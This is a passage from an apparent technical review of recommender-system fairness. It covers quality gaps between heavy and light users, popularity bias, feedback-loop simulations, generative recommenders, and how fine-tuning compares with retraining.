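NeuMF and VAECF serve both heavy and light users poorly on Epinions. Their raw scores are 0.08 for heavy users and 0.04 for light users, on a scale where a perfect list gets 1, but the chart shows these scores as nearly 1.0 and about 0.6.

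The rescaled gap also depends on which other models are in the chart. If the lowest score is WMF's 0.022 for light users, NeuMF's score for light users rescales to 0.34. Adding a random recommender that scores close to zero raises that to about 0.51. Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024), in *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization*, kept this scaling when they extended the work to compare users with mainstream and less mainstream tastes. They found that mainstream users also got better recommendations, but readers cannot tell from the charts how large either gap is.

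A very accurate model doesn't need to have a large user gap. In the study of places, Rahmani and colleagues divided users into four groups by activity and averaged the difference in quality over all six pairs of groups. On check-ins from the social network Gowalla, the most accurate model was LORE, which uses the context of each visit. Its nDCG was 0.050, compared with 0.045 for VAECF, but VAECF's average difference between groups was only about a sixth of LORE's.

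### Popularity lift and taste

Heavy and light users can receive recommendations of very different quality but have almost the same popularity lift. For NeuMF on Epinions, heavy users had twice the nDCG of light users, but Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues found a lift of almost exactly 2 for both groups, meaning the recommended items were about three times as popular as the items in users' histories. Re-ranking closed 86% of the quality gap but left both lifts at about 1.9. Across all their experiments, they found no significant correlation between the improvement in the quality gap and the change in lift.

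Lift varies much more with users' taste for popular items. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) divided 3,000 users in each of three datasets into equal groups by how strongly they favored popular items. With a method that recommends what similar users liked, the lift on MovieLens was 0.64 for the users least interested in popular films and 0.20 for those most interested. On the anime site MyAnimeList, the corresponding lifts were 0.74 and 0.08. The users least interested in popular items also had the least accurate rating predictions in every test.

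The exception was the music service Last.fm, where the least mainstream listeners had the lowest lift (0.52, compared with about 0.8 for the others), although the predictions for them were still the least accurate. Kowald attributes this to the measure, which counts each artist in a listener's history only once. By this measure, someone who plays an obscure band 500 times and ten famous artists once each has a mainstream history, so a list of famous artists looks like a good match. Kowald proposes weighting each item by how often the user played it.

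These groups differ in taste, and Kowald did not compare heavy with light users, so a large lift for niche listeners is not evidence that light users get a worse match.

### Why training favours heavy users

A model has more evidence about each heavy user than about each light user, and its item vectors fit heavy users' tastes first. The strength of the second advantage depends on the training setup.

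Many recommenders train on pairs of items. For each recorded interaction (a positive example), the system picks an item that the user has not interacted with (a negative example). It then adjusts the vectors so that the positive scores higher. If s₊ and s₋ are the two scores, the error is

−ln(1 / (1 + e^−(s₊ − s₋)))

If the positive scores 2 and the negative 1, the error is 0.31, and if the scores are reversed, it is 1.31. In the standard version, a user with 400 interactions supplies 400 pairs in each pass through the data, while a user with 20 supplies 20. Other versions, including the common implementation of LightGCN, draw the same number of pairs for every user. This gives light users more weight, but it reuses their few interactions many times, which adds no new information about them.

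In *On User-side Fairness in Negative Sampling for Recommender Systems*, Xuan, Sanderson and colleagues split users into four equal groups by activity. They then tested how seven ways of choosing negatives affect the gap between these groups, using matrix factorisation and LightGCN.

| Dataset | Share of interactions, most active quarter | Share of interactions, least active quarter |
|---|---|---|
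| MovieLens 1M | 64% | 5% |
| Amazon Beauty | 51% | 12% |
| Book-Crossing | 80% | 3% |
| Pinterest | 35% | 19% |

On the first three datasets, the most active quarter of users had up to 60% higher nDCG than the average user, and each of the other quarters was below average. None of the seven methods removed the gap. On Pinterest, where the groups contribute more evenly, all four received recommendations of nearly the same quality.

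Xuan and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with the imbalance in the data. The contrast with Pinterest supports this, but they tested only four datasets, and their other results are less consistent. Book-Crossing has the most unequal data of the four, yet its recall varied much less between groups than MovieLens recall (0.08 compared with 0.31 for matrix factorisation with random negatives, where 0 means equal recall). This may be partly because recall is capped for users with many hidden items. Xuan and colleagues also cite a contrary study by Ji and colleagues, in which users with long histories got relatively poor recommendations and users with more recent interactions got better ones.

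The next experiment increased the number of negatives for each positive from 1 to 4, 8 and 16. Average quality usually improved. The most active quarter of users always gained, and gained most with 16 negatives. The least active quarter sometimes did worse than with a single negative, and when it gained, the gain often peaked at 4 or 8. A developer who looked only at the average would choose 16 and miss the loss among the least active users.

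This is probably because some "negatives" are items the user would have liked but never came across. A heavy user's many positives outweigh these mistakes, and the extra comparisons help the model distinguish what that user likes from what they don't. A light user has too few positives to offset the mistakes.

Xuan and colleagues gave each group its own number of negative samples. On the Amazon data with matrix factorisation, they used 1 for the least active quarter of users, 2 for the next and 16 for the two most active quarters. Recall rose from 0.0554 to 0.0569 for the least active quarter and from 0.0706 to 0.0718 overall. The gains are small, but no group's recommendations got worse on average. On Book-Crossing, the same approach reduced the variation in recall between groups by 23%.

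### Heavy users with niche tastes

Heavy users have a greater number of popular items in their histories, so it is easy to confuse activity with a taste for popular items. But in the study of places, the average popularity of a user's places fell slightly as the history got longer (a correlation of −0.08 in both datasets), so the lightest users had, if anything, slightly more mainstream tastes.

Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, treat activity and taste as separate dimensions. They split users at the median of each, using data on Gowalla check-ins, Yelp reviews and Amazon book reviews. This produces four groups of similar size that supply very different amounts of data:

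| Group | Share of users | Share of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Light, mainstream | 23–27% | 10–13% |
| Light, niche | 24–27% | 11–13% |
| Heavy, mainstream | 23–27% | 33–41% |
| Heavy, niche | 23–26% | 39–45% |

Liu and colleagues tested whether heavy users with niche tastes are more common than chance would produce. They repeatedly swapped items between random pairs of interactions, which kept every user's activity and every item's popularity the same. In all three datasets, the real number of heavy niche users was more than two standard deviations above the average in the shuffled data.

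Liu and colleagues trained LightGCN on a random fifth of the users, added users from one group at a time, and measured how much recommendations improved for the original fifth. Adding heavy niche users improved overall recall the most on all three datasets. Adding light mainstream users often helped the least.

Some heavy users supply the evidence a model needs to recommend tail items to anyone, so heavy users do not simply crowd out others. Giving all heavy users less weight in training would also reduce the influence of the users who supply this evidence.

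Liu and colleagues instead gave more weight to both active users and less popular items. With matrix factorisation, recall rose by 20% on average. With LightGCN, which was already far more accurate, it rose by only 1.2%. Much of the improvement came from the weight on items. On Gowalla with matrix factorisation, the best setting gave no extra weight to activity. The method reduced the total weight of light users, and Liu and colleagues reported results for niche users as a group but not for light users. The method may therefore reduce popularity bias while widening the gap between heavy and light users.

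### How the user gap and the item gap affect each other

Both gaps come from the uneven log, but reducing one does not reliably reduce the other. Naghiaei and colleagues tested this by re-ranking lists to reduce the user gap, the item gap or both. They measured the item gap as the share of recommended places given to the top 20% of items (the head) minus the share given to the remaining 80% (the tail). This gap is zero when the head and tail each get half the places.

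Reducing the user gap barely helped tail items. Averaged over the four models, the item gap fell from 0.840 to 0.838 on Epinions and from 0.458 to 0.455 on Gowalla. Naghiaei and colleagues suspect this is because heavy users are only 5% of users, so changing their lists barely affects total exposure.

Reducing the item gap made the relative user gap slightly worse, from 0.380 to 0.388 on Epinions and from 0.221 to 0.227 on Gowalla. The effect is clearest with PF. On Epinions, re-ranking raised the tail's share of places from 17% to 38%, while nDCG rose from 0.0751 to 0.0757 for heavy users and fell from 0.0298 to 0.0280 for light users. The same happened with PF on Gowalla, where the tail's share rose from 30% to 50%. A model has little evidence for matching a tail item to a light user, because the item has few interactions and the user has a short history. For a heavy user, it at least has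 a long history.

A platform that promotes tail items to help creators may therefore worsen recommendations for users, including those it already serves worst. The effect in these tests was small, and the true effect may be smaller, because popular items dominate offline test data.

### Is better service for heavy users unfair?

The obvious objection to calling the gap between heavy and light users unfair is that a recommender should do better for people who have given it more data. A bookseller gives better suggestions to a regular customer than to a stranger, and people don't usually consider that discrimination. Activity is also an unusual basis for a complaint of unfairness. In their later survey, Li and colleagues explain that group fairness usually concerns characteristics people cannot freely choose, such as sex, race and age. Most people can become heavy users of a film service by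 watching more films.

Research on user gaps has mostly not answered this objection. Li and colleagues (2021) call the gap unfair because biases in the data and the algorithm cause it. That explains where the gap comes from, but a bookseller knows regular customers better for the same kind of reason.

One measure does require the evaluator to choose a target. In the study of places, Rahmani and colleagues compared that target with how each model spread quality over the four activity groups. When the target was an equal share for every group, LORE was the least fair of seven models on Gowalla and VAECF was the fairest. When the target gave 70% to the most active group, LORE became the fairest. LORE's ranking therefore depends on the target, and the measure cannot determine which target is right.

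Xuan and colleagues reply that light users include newcomers, and can also include older people and people on low incomes who have less digital skill or access. If so, activity is a proxy for characteristics that people did not choose. This is a serious concern for services such as job sites, where a poor recommendation can do harm. However, Xuan and colleagues did not measure who the light users in their data were, and the argument is weaker for a film service.

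Platforms also have a practical reason to care about light users' experience, which would hold even if the gap were perfectly fair. Light users are the large majority in most of these definitions, so improving their recommendation lists raises average quality, and badly served users may leave, as a later section discusses.

The most convincing reply separates the part of the gap caused by missing data from the part caused by the platform's choices. A model cannot learn someone's tastes as well from three clicks as from three hundred, but it can be trained with a number of negative samples that suits people with three clicks. If a platform uses 16 negatives because that raises the average score, and light users get worse recommendations as a result, that loss comes from the platform's choice. To estimate the avoidable part of the gap, researchers would have to compare light users' scores with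 the best scores that any training setup achieves for people with equally short histories. The usual measure compares light users with heavy users, so it mixes the two parts.

Every heavy user was once a light one. If light users soon become heavy users, the gap is temporary and the bookseller comparison is fair. If poor early recommendations drive people away, some of them will never supply the data needed for better ones. Deldjoo and colleagues distinguish static definitions of fairness, which assume that a user's activity level stays the same, from dynamic ones, which allow it to change. All the user gaps measured here are static, so they cannot show whether light users become heavy users or leave.

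## Does the gap widen when a recommender learns from its own recommendations?

Most evidence on this question comes from simulations in which artificial users react to recommendation lists, because a platform cannot run the same period both with and without a recommender that learns from its own lists. In most of these simulations, exposure becomes more concentrated on a few items over time. The feedback loop explains only part of this, and several of the results depend on how the artificial users behave.

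### Three sources of the item gap

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, trace the exposure gap between popular and unpopular items to three sources. Items have audiences of different sizes, models score items with many clicks higher than items with few, and each model trains on clicks on earlier models' recommendations.

Suppose 400 of a site's 1,000 users would like film A and 40 would like film B. The site first shows each film to 100 random users, so A gets about 40 clicks and B about 4. Each film has reached a tenth of its potential audience. But a model trained on these clicks has ten times as much evidence for A, so it will tend to score A higher, even for a user who would like both films equally. If its recommendations then bring A another 150 clicks and B another 3, A will have reached 48% of its potential audience and B 18%. The next model will train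 on 190 clicks for A and 7 for B, a ratio of 27 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, so it will probably favour A even more.

The middle step, in which the model turns a difference in evidence into a difference in scores, is very regular. Any table of predicted scores is a sum of simple patterns, ranked from strongest to weakest, each with one number per user and one per item. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) reports that the item numbers in the strongest pattern are almost exactly proportional to the items' popularity. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, was above 0.98 for matrix factorisation and two graph-based models on three datasets. Personal taste therefore affects the scores mainly through the weaker patterns.

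### A simulation with and without the loop

To separate the three sources, Zhu and colleagues needed to know what every user would like, which is not in any real log. They took 1,000 random users each from MovieLens 1M and Ciao, a product review site, filled in the missing entries with matrix factorisation, and treated the completed tables as the truth. In these tables, the average user likes about 224 of 3,406 films, or 168 of 2,410 Ciao products. Audience sizes are more unequal for the films (Gini coefficient 0.64) than for the products (0.44).

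The simulation began by showing each user 20 random items and training a matrix factorisation model on the clicks. Users then arrived one at a time for 40,000 visits, an average of 40 each, and got a list of 20 items on each visit. The chance that a user looked at an item followed the logarithmic position discount, and users clicked the items they looked at and liked. The system retrained the model on all the clicks so far after every 50 visits, 800 times in total. Zhu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times.

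They measured bias with the true positive rate, an item's clicks so far divided by its audience, the number of users who like it. They then computed a Gini coefficient of these rates, sorting the items by audience size instead of by rate. This version runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if a greater share of the audience clicks on items with large audiences, and 0 if audience size makes no difference. For films A and B above, it is 0 after the random lists and 0.23 after the first personalised ones.

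The Gini coefficient rose quickly under matrix factorisation and stayed high until the end. It came close to its level under a popularity ranking, which ordered items by their clicks so far, while random lists kept it near zero. Matrix factorisation still collected by far the most clicks. Random lists eventually overtook the popularity ranking in total clicks.

Zhu and colleagues then removed the feedback loop by training the model only on clicks from random lists, which they showed to 50 random users after every 50 personalised visits. The Gini still rose, but much more slowly.

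The size of this difference is hard to interpret because the model without the loop also had much less data, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of having more clicks. A user looks at about seven items on a random list and likes 6.6% of films, so each list produces about half a click. Even after 40,000 random lists, the training data would fill only about 0.5% of the table. The amount of data affects bias on its own. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model once on each of eight versions of the film data, with 0.01% to 3.2% of the cells filled, bias first rose with more data and then fell. They suggest that more data strengthens the model's preference for popular items but also helps it learn who likes what, and that the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

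Unequal audience sizes have a clearer effect. Across five versions of the film data, with Gini coefficients for audience size from 0.37 to 0.64, greater inequality produced more bias, both in a single round and over the whole simulation. It also produced more clicks, because a model can easily find a film that many people like and recommend it to the right people.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that unequal audience sizes and model bias are the main sources of the gap, and that the feedback loop intensifies it. Their results support this, although some of the inequality in audience size may not reflect real demand. They used matrix factorisation to fill in the simulation's "true" preferences from a real log, so earlier exposure and model bias may have contributed to that inequality.

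### A formula for the loop

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, describe how popularity accumulates with a short recursion. Let |D| be the number of ratings in the log and P the average popularity of the rated items, with each rating counting once. Suppose the recommended items are more popular than this by an amount θ, so their average is P + θ. If users add K ratings of recommended items, the new average is

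(|D| × P + K × (P + θ)) / (|D| + K) = P + Kθ / (|D| + K)

If a log holds a million ratings, each round adds 6,000, and recommended items are on average 100 ratings more popular than those in the log, then the log's average popularity, counting each rating once, rises by 6,000 × 100 / 1,006,000, or about 0.6 ratings per round. If the excess stays at 100, the total rise over 20 rounds is about 11 ratings. This is slow, because the average film in MovieLens 1M has 270 ratings, and the average that counts each rating once is higher still.

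The recursion assumes the excess popularity it is meant to explain. Mansoury and colleagues define this excess, θ, as positive in every round, so average popularity rises in every round. If θ were zero, the average would stay the same, and if it were negative, the average would fall. The formula can show how fast an existing excess feeds back into the data, but not why the excess exists or persists.

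The formula also leaves out that each new rating makes its film more popular. Suppose two films have 3 ratings and 1 rating, so that P = (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 2.5. If the popular film gets one more rating, P becomes (4 × 4 + 1) / 5 = 3.4, while the formula gives 2.6. If the unpopular film gets it instead, P still rises to 2.6, even though the ratings are now more evenly divided. So when popularity means a raw count of ratings, a rise in average popularity as the log grows is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

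Mansoury and colleagues also ran a simulation on MovieLens 1M with three algorithms:

- a method that recommends what similar users liked
- a version of matrix factorisation that trains on pairs of items, called BPR
- a list of the most popular films that the user has not yet rated

In each of 20 rounds, the algorithm trained on 80% of the ratings and gave every user a list of recommendations. The simulated users then picked films from their lists with a probability that fell exponentially with rank, and the new ratings went into the log. The average popularity of the recommendations rose for all three algorithms, and coverage fell. BPR changed the most, losing much of its fairly high initial coverage. The fall in coverage is a stronger result than the rise in popularity, because the size of the log does not affect coverage in the same way.

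This simulation's rating formula multiplies a film's average rating by the spread of the user's ratings, then adds the user's average rating. For a user with an average of 3.6 and a spread of 1, a film with an average of 3.5 gets 7.1, which the simulation cuts to the maximum of 5. Unless the code rescales the film's average first, nearly every simulated rating is a 5. This problem affects only the method based on similar users, since the other two methods don't use rating values.

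### Whose profiles change most

In the same simulation, the mix of genres in users' histories moved further from its starting point in every round under all three algorithms, and the profiles of men and women became more alike. Chaney and colleagues (discussed in a later section) had also found that the feedback loop makes users more similar.

Women's profiles changed significantly more than men's. Women were 28% of the users and gave about a quarter of the ratings, so the overall genre mix at the start was closer to the men's. Over the 20 rounds, the genre mix in women's profiles moved toward that starting mix, while the men's moved slightly away from it. Mansoury and colleagues conclude that the loop affects the minority group more. They stress that the change is in the recorded profiles, not in people's tastes.

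Some of the difference may come from the length of the histories. The women had an average of 144 ratings each and the men 174. If every user adds one film per round, 20 rounds lengthen the average woman's history by 14% and the average man's by 11%, so the shorter history changes faster. If so, the loop would also reshape light users' profiles faster than heavy users'. Mansoury and colleagues only suggest grouping users by profile size as future work, so their simulation does not directly measure the gap between heavy and light users.

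### Concentration without rising popularity

A feedback loop can concentrate exposure without favouring the most popular items. In *Exploring Longitudinal Effects of Session-based Recommendations*, Ferraro, Jannach and Serra (2020) simulated music services whose only information about a listener is what they have played in the current session. They used two sets of listening records, one from Last.fm and one from music posts on Twitter. For each session, they picked one track at random, generated a playlist of 30 tracks from it, assumed the listener played a random 10 of them, and added those plays to the data. They retrained the models after every third round, ten times in all.

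The Gini coefficient rose and coverage fell on both datasets for all four methods tested: two neural models (GRU4REC and NARM), a method that copies from similar sessions (SKNN), and a simple baseline that recommends the greatest hits of similar artists. But on the Twitter data, the average popularity of the recommended tracks rose for NARM and stayed about the same for SKNN and GRU4REC.

These results are compatible. If a system spreads its recommendations over 100 tracks with 20 plays each and later over 50 of them, exposure is more concentrated, but the recommended tracks still average 20 plays. A rising Gini can therefore reflect a widening exposure gap among items of similar popularity, which a comparison of head and tail items would not show.

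The choice of algorithm made a large difference to concentration, even when accuracy was similar. In the first round on the Last.fm data, SKNN and NARM had almost the same F1 (0.199 and 0.196), but SKNN's Gini was 0.56 and NARM's was 0.71. Ferraro and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which some algorithms reduced concentration over time.

Whether variety falls also depends on whether researchers measure it per person or across the whole market. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated an online shop and periodically retrained each recommender on new purchases. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of products, while total sales became more concentrated for most recommenders. This can happen when, for example, shoppers who used to buy only gardening books start buying the same bestselling novels as everyone else. *The Diversity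 Paradox revisited* (2026) calls this the diversity paradox and traces it to work from 2009. A platform that only tracks how varied each person's purchases are could miss the growing gap between popular and unpopular items.

### Creators over a longer period

Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated a social network in which 1,000 accounts post, comment and react. Each feed shows 12 posts, posts expire after 36 hours, and accounts comment on or react to a random post in their feed. Some posts get more reactions early by chance. When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, these early differences almost entirely determined later exposure. The correlation between a post's popularity at two hours old and its later exposure was 0.98.

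This simulation had no differences in quality or taste, so the three-source account needs a small addition. If the recommender ranks items by popularity, chance can create the initial inequality that the loop then amplifies.

The popularity ranking showed fewer than 2% of posts to anyone in the first 30 days. Inequality between creators, however, fell as Morini and colleagues extended the simulation:

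| Simulated period | Gini across posts | Gini across creators | Creators shown at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.99 | 0.85 | 29% |
| 60 days | 0.99 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 90 days | 0.99 | 0.64 | 67% |

The ranking spread exposure as unequally on day 90 as on day 1. But posts expire and new ones replace them, and chance decides which posts get the most exposure, so over time more creators have had a popular post. The creator figures add up all exposure since the start, so they fall for the same reason as the cumulative Gini in the earlier example with two updates.

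The inequality persisted when the advantage was permanent. In another version, up to 60% of each feed came from followed accounts, and the system ranked posts by popularity separately within that part and within the rest. The creators' Gini was 0.73 after 30 days and still about 0.71 after 90, because the same well-connected creators kept their advantage. By then, the feed that ranked everyone's posts together looked more equal, with a Gini of 0.64, although it had never shown a third of the creators. The feed with followed accounts had shown every creator at least once.

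Collaborative filtering, which recommended posts that similar users had liked, spread exposure almost evenly. Morini and colleagues warn against applying this result to real platforms. Reactions were random and the supply of posts kept changing, so the method had no stable popularity pattern to learn, whereas real logs have one.

Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026) examine the very long run mathematically in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*. In their model, a user's attention to a channel is a weighted average of how many of the user's contacts engaged with it, its share of all engagement, and its quality. If quality has no weight, and every user can influence every other directly or through contacts, one channel always ends up with all the attention. Any channel that starts with at least one supporter could be that channel.

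If quality has any weight, no monopoly is permanent. But Ravazzi and colleagues prove that when the weight is small, one channel dominates for long periods before another replaces it, and that the length of these periods is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the weight. If the weight falls from 1% to 0.1%, a monopoly lasts about ten times as long. A long but temporary monopoly could therefore look permanent in a simulation that stops after a few dozen updates. A platform can also prevent permanent monopolies by giving every channel a small amount of exposure regardless of its popularity.

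### Generative recommenders

The recommenders described so far give each item a score. Generative recommenders, which several large platforms now use, instead write out a code for the item they recommend, which for a toaster might be 17-4-201. They produce the code one part, or token, at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence. To create the codes, the system first turns each item's description into a vector. The closest vector in a fixed list gives the first token. The system then subtracts that closest vector from the item's vector and repeats the process on what is left to get the next token. Similar items therefore tend to share their first tokens.

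At each step, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token and keeps only the few most likely partial codes, a procedure called beam search. Dropping a partial code removes every item whose code starts that way. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) points out that this can remove an item that a separate model would have ranked highly for the same user. According to *ReSID* (2026), partial codes of popular items quickly fill the available places and push out those of unpopular items.

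Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, tested three generative recommenders and found that head items, the most popular 20%, filled more than 97% of the places on the recommendation lists. For one recommender, the hit rate was up to 45 times higher for head items than for tail items. Increasing that model's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters did not reduce the bias.

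The first proposed cause is the training method. When a token is the right answer in a training example, training moves its vector toward the user's vector with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. When the token is wrong, training moves its vector away with a strength of p. Suppose a rare token is right in 1 of 1,000 examples and the model gives it a probability of 1% each time. The total push toward users is 0.99 and the total push away is 999 × 0.01, or about 10, so the token becomes less likely.

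This explains why rare tokens get low probabilities, but not why those probabilities would be too low. If p falls to the token's true frequency of 0.1%, the two pushes balance and the movement stops. Yin and colleagues treat the pushes toward users as negligible for tail tokens, and this approximation removes the balance. Beam search may account for much of the bias they measured, since a list of the most likely items can contain only head items even if every probability is correct.

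Their second point is stronger. If the model overestimates popular tokens, the errors multiply. Suppose it overstates a head token's advantage over a tail token by a factor of 1.5 at each of three steps where a tail item's code competes with popular items' codes. The head item's advantage is then overstated by 1.5³, or about 3.4. Because standard methods assign codes without regard to popularity, a tail item may face this competition at any step. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) reports that the bias grows at each step, with an average amplification of 246% for the most popular group of tokens, and that it is worse for later tokens. *CRAB* (Chen and Nag, 2026) finds that the codes are also uneven and pass on the popularity bias in past interactions.

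These studies measure bias in a single round. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) tests what happens over 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining. It compares two generative models, TIGER and OneRec, with two traditional models, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which predict the next item from the order of a user's past items. A language model played each user, with a profile based on a real Amazon customer's history, and chose one product from a list of five in each round.

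The Gini of exposure generally rose for all four models in both of the product categories they tested. The figures for toys and games were:

| Model | Type | Gini, round 1 | Gini, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.903 | 0.916 |

The generative models drifted less, but their exposure was so concentrated at the start that it had little room to get worse, and they were still the most concentrated at the end. For office products, all four models finished between 0.966 and 0.993. The highest possible value is 0.998, which would mean that everyone got the same five products.

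Yang and colleagues conclude that generative models are generally less likely to narrow what each user sees or make users' lists alike. The evidence is fairly clear for office products. By the last round, two users' lists overlapped on average by 0.22 with SASRec, which is not generative, and by 0.06 with OneRec, which is (1 means identical lists). For toys and games, the overlap was lowest with TIGER (0.014), another generative model, but highest with OneRec (0.057, compared with 0.050 for SASRec). The result therefore depends on the specific model and the dataset as well as on whether the model is generative.

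The loop also narrowed the range of codes that the generative models produced. With TIGER on office products, the ten most common first tokens accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Variety fell by 54% for the first token but only 13% for the third, so the model kept recommending different products, but from fewer broad groups. OneRec narrowed less, and its largest version, with 3 billion parameters, used about twice as many different first tokens at the end as its smallest. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that larger models are just as biased toward head items, because a model can draw on more groups and still pick the popular products in each.

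### What the simulated users assume

The simulations make very different assumptions about how people respond to recommendations. They also differ in how much of the final log is simulated behaviour, which affects how strong the feedback loop can be.

| Study | What a simulated user does | Simulated interactions per real one by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Clicks items from a fixed set of likes | The whole log is simulated |
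| Mansoury and colleagues | Picks films by their rank on the list | About 0.1, with one film per round |
| Ferraro and colleagues | Plays a random third of the playlist | About 18 (Last.fm) and 36 (Twitter) |
| Morini and colleagues | Responds to a random post | The whole log is simulated |
| Yang and colleagues | Chooses one of five products to suit a profile | About 1.4 (office) and 1.7 (toys) |

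In the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, users never reject a popular film because it doesn't suit them, so any excess popularity on the lists goes straight into the log, which partly explains the rise in popularity. The music simulation by Ferraro and colleagues has the same weakness, and its simulated plays soon outnumber the real ones. They acknowledge that assuming all listening comes from recommendations amplifies the effects. They found the same trends when they repeated the simulation with a fifth of the sessions, but simulated plays would still have outnumbered real ones by about seven to one on the Twitter data. They expect a different share of played tracks to change the speed of the drift but not its direction.

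Zhu and colleagues' result is more convincing in this respect, because their users click only what they like and the gap still grows. But those users' tastes never change, and no new items arrive. Yang and colleagues let tastes change, but they did not check their simulated shoppers against real ones and ran each setup only once. They recommend using the results to compare models, not to estimate the size of the effects on a real site.

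Changing how simulated users behave can reverse the drift. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), users chose at random from the items they were offered and gave positive feedback on all of them. The recommended items started out very popular and became less popular over time. When the simulated users preferred popular items, the items they consumed were more popular overall.

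People may choose items for their popularity, which none of the simulations in the table models directly. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) distinguishes people who treat popularity as a sign of quality from people who enjoy something more because many others know it. If popularity is only an unreliable sign of quality, a recommender that learns from these choices will significantly harm users by promoting worse items. If people value popularity for its own sake, a recommender that widens the item gap just as much may still serve them reasonably well.

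*Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* (Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui, 2020) makes the strictest assumptions. It proves that a user of a typical recommender eventually stops discovering new kinds of items. The proof assumes that users see only what the system recommends, that they give feedback on all of it, and that the system always prefers kinds of items close to those already seen. The last assumption almost guarantees the result, because once there are enough familiar kinds of items to fill the list, a system that always ranks them first has no room for new ones. The paper therefore also tests systems that deliberately include some random items.

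The simulations in the table don't let people find items through search, friends or advertising. On a real platform, some new data comes from these sources, which can dilute the recommender's effect. In the recursion above, if half of the 6,000 new ratings came from elsewhere and had the same average popularity as the existing data, the average would rise by 0.3 per round instead of 0.6.

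## Does the way a model is updated change how the gap moves?

The simulations all depend on invented users. Researchers can avoid this by replaying a real log in the order it was recorded. They train a model on the earliest interactions and split the rest into periods. They update the model with each period's data in turn and, after each update, test how well it predicts what users did next. Comparing several update methods on the same log shows whether the choice of method affects the gap.

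A replay uses real interactions, but users made those choices while looking at some other system's lists. The data for the fourth period therefore stay the same whatever a model recommends after its third update, which removes the feedback loop. A replay can show how update methods cope with the same changes in users, items and tastes, but not how each method would have changed the data.

### Fine-tuning and retraining on the same log

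Yoo and colleagues ran the most detailed replay of a user gap to test FADE, their method for fair fine-tuning. They used MovieLens 1M and ratings from ModCloth, a women's clothing shop, and counted any rating above two stars as positive. They trained a model on the first 60% of the MovieLens data (70% for ModCloth) and split the next 28% (21%) into seven equal periods, each with about 33,000 ratings for MovieLens and 2,500 for ModCloth. They used the last period only for testing, which left six updates.

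One study compared three update policies for matrix factorisation and a neural model: never updating, full retraining and fine-tuning. After each update, it measured the gap in recommendation quality between men and women on MovieLens, and between smaller and larger customers on ModCloth, using the interactions that followed. The gap under fine-tuning was on average 14.79% smaller than under retraining. Retraining tended to leave a wider gap than never updating, while fine-tuning tended to leave a narrower one.

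This seems to conflict with the paper's opening chart, in which the gap grows over time under fine-tuning. Both can be true, because an average over periods reveals little about drift. Suppose the never-updated model's gap stays at 0.030, while the fine-tuned model's gap climbs steadily from 0.015 to 0.035. The fine-tuned model has a smaller average gap, 0.025, even though its gap more than doubled and ended up wider. The main results also come from testing each model on all the remaining periods, so the test data shrink with every update, which may cause some of the movement in the gap.

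The figures for overall quality are contradictory. Yoo and colleagues report that retraining improved on the never-updated model by 9.01% and fine-tuning by 4.61%, but also that fine-tuning beat retraining in every case. If fine-tuning had, its average improvement would be larger. It was clearly faster, though, taking 2.4 seconds per update on average, compared with 774 seconds for retraining.

### Why the update method might matter

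Yoo and colleagues explain the difference by how much each method relies on old data. In their analysis, each round of fine-tuning minimises a mixture of the error on the new data, with weight 1 − γ, and everything the model was minimising before, with weight γ. Old data therefore lose influence exponentially. Retraining gives every interaction the same weight. The table shows the result after six updates with the MovieLens proportions, if γ is 0.5:

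| Data | Weight under fine-tuning | Weight under retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training data | 1.6% | 71.4% |
| Period 1 | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Period 2 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Period 3 | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Period 4 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Period 5 | 25.0% | 4.8% |
| Period 6 | 50.0% | 4.8% |

The theorems bound the error that each method can make on the next period. Part of the error comes from the difference between past and current behaviour, and fine-tuning reduces this part by giving older data less weight. The rest comes from limited data, and fine-tuning does worse on this part. In the example, a fine-tuned model is about as prone to chance errors as a model trained on only three periods of data. A retrained model uses the whole log, which keeps growing, so a fine-tuned model should eventually fall behind.

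When Yoo and colleagues continued the MovieLens replay beyond the main experiment, matrix factorisation with fine-tuning at first did better than the retrained version and later did worse. They recommend fine-tuning until quality starts to fall, then retraining from scratch and repeating the cycle.

The theorems bound the sum of the recommendation error and a fairness penalty. That sum can fall without the gap narrowing, so the theorems do not explain the smaller gap. The evidence that fine-tuning narrows the gap comes only from the experiments on two datasets.

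Those experiments also do not compare heavy with light users, although the favoured groups have somewhat more data per person. Men on MovieLens have about 145 positive ratings each and women 122, while ModCloth's "Small" users have 2.3 and its "Large" users 1.9. The favoured group is also about 2.5 times the size of the other group on MovieLens and 3.2 times on ModCloth. Activity, group size and real differences in taste could all contribute to the gap, and the replay does not separate their effects.

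### Building fairness into the update

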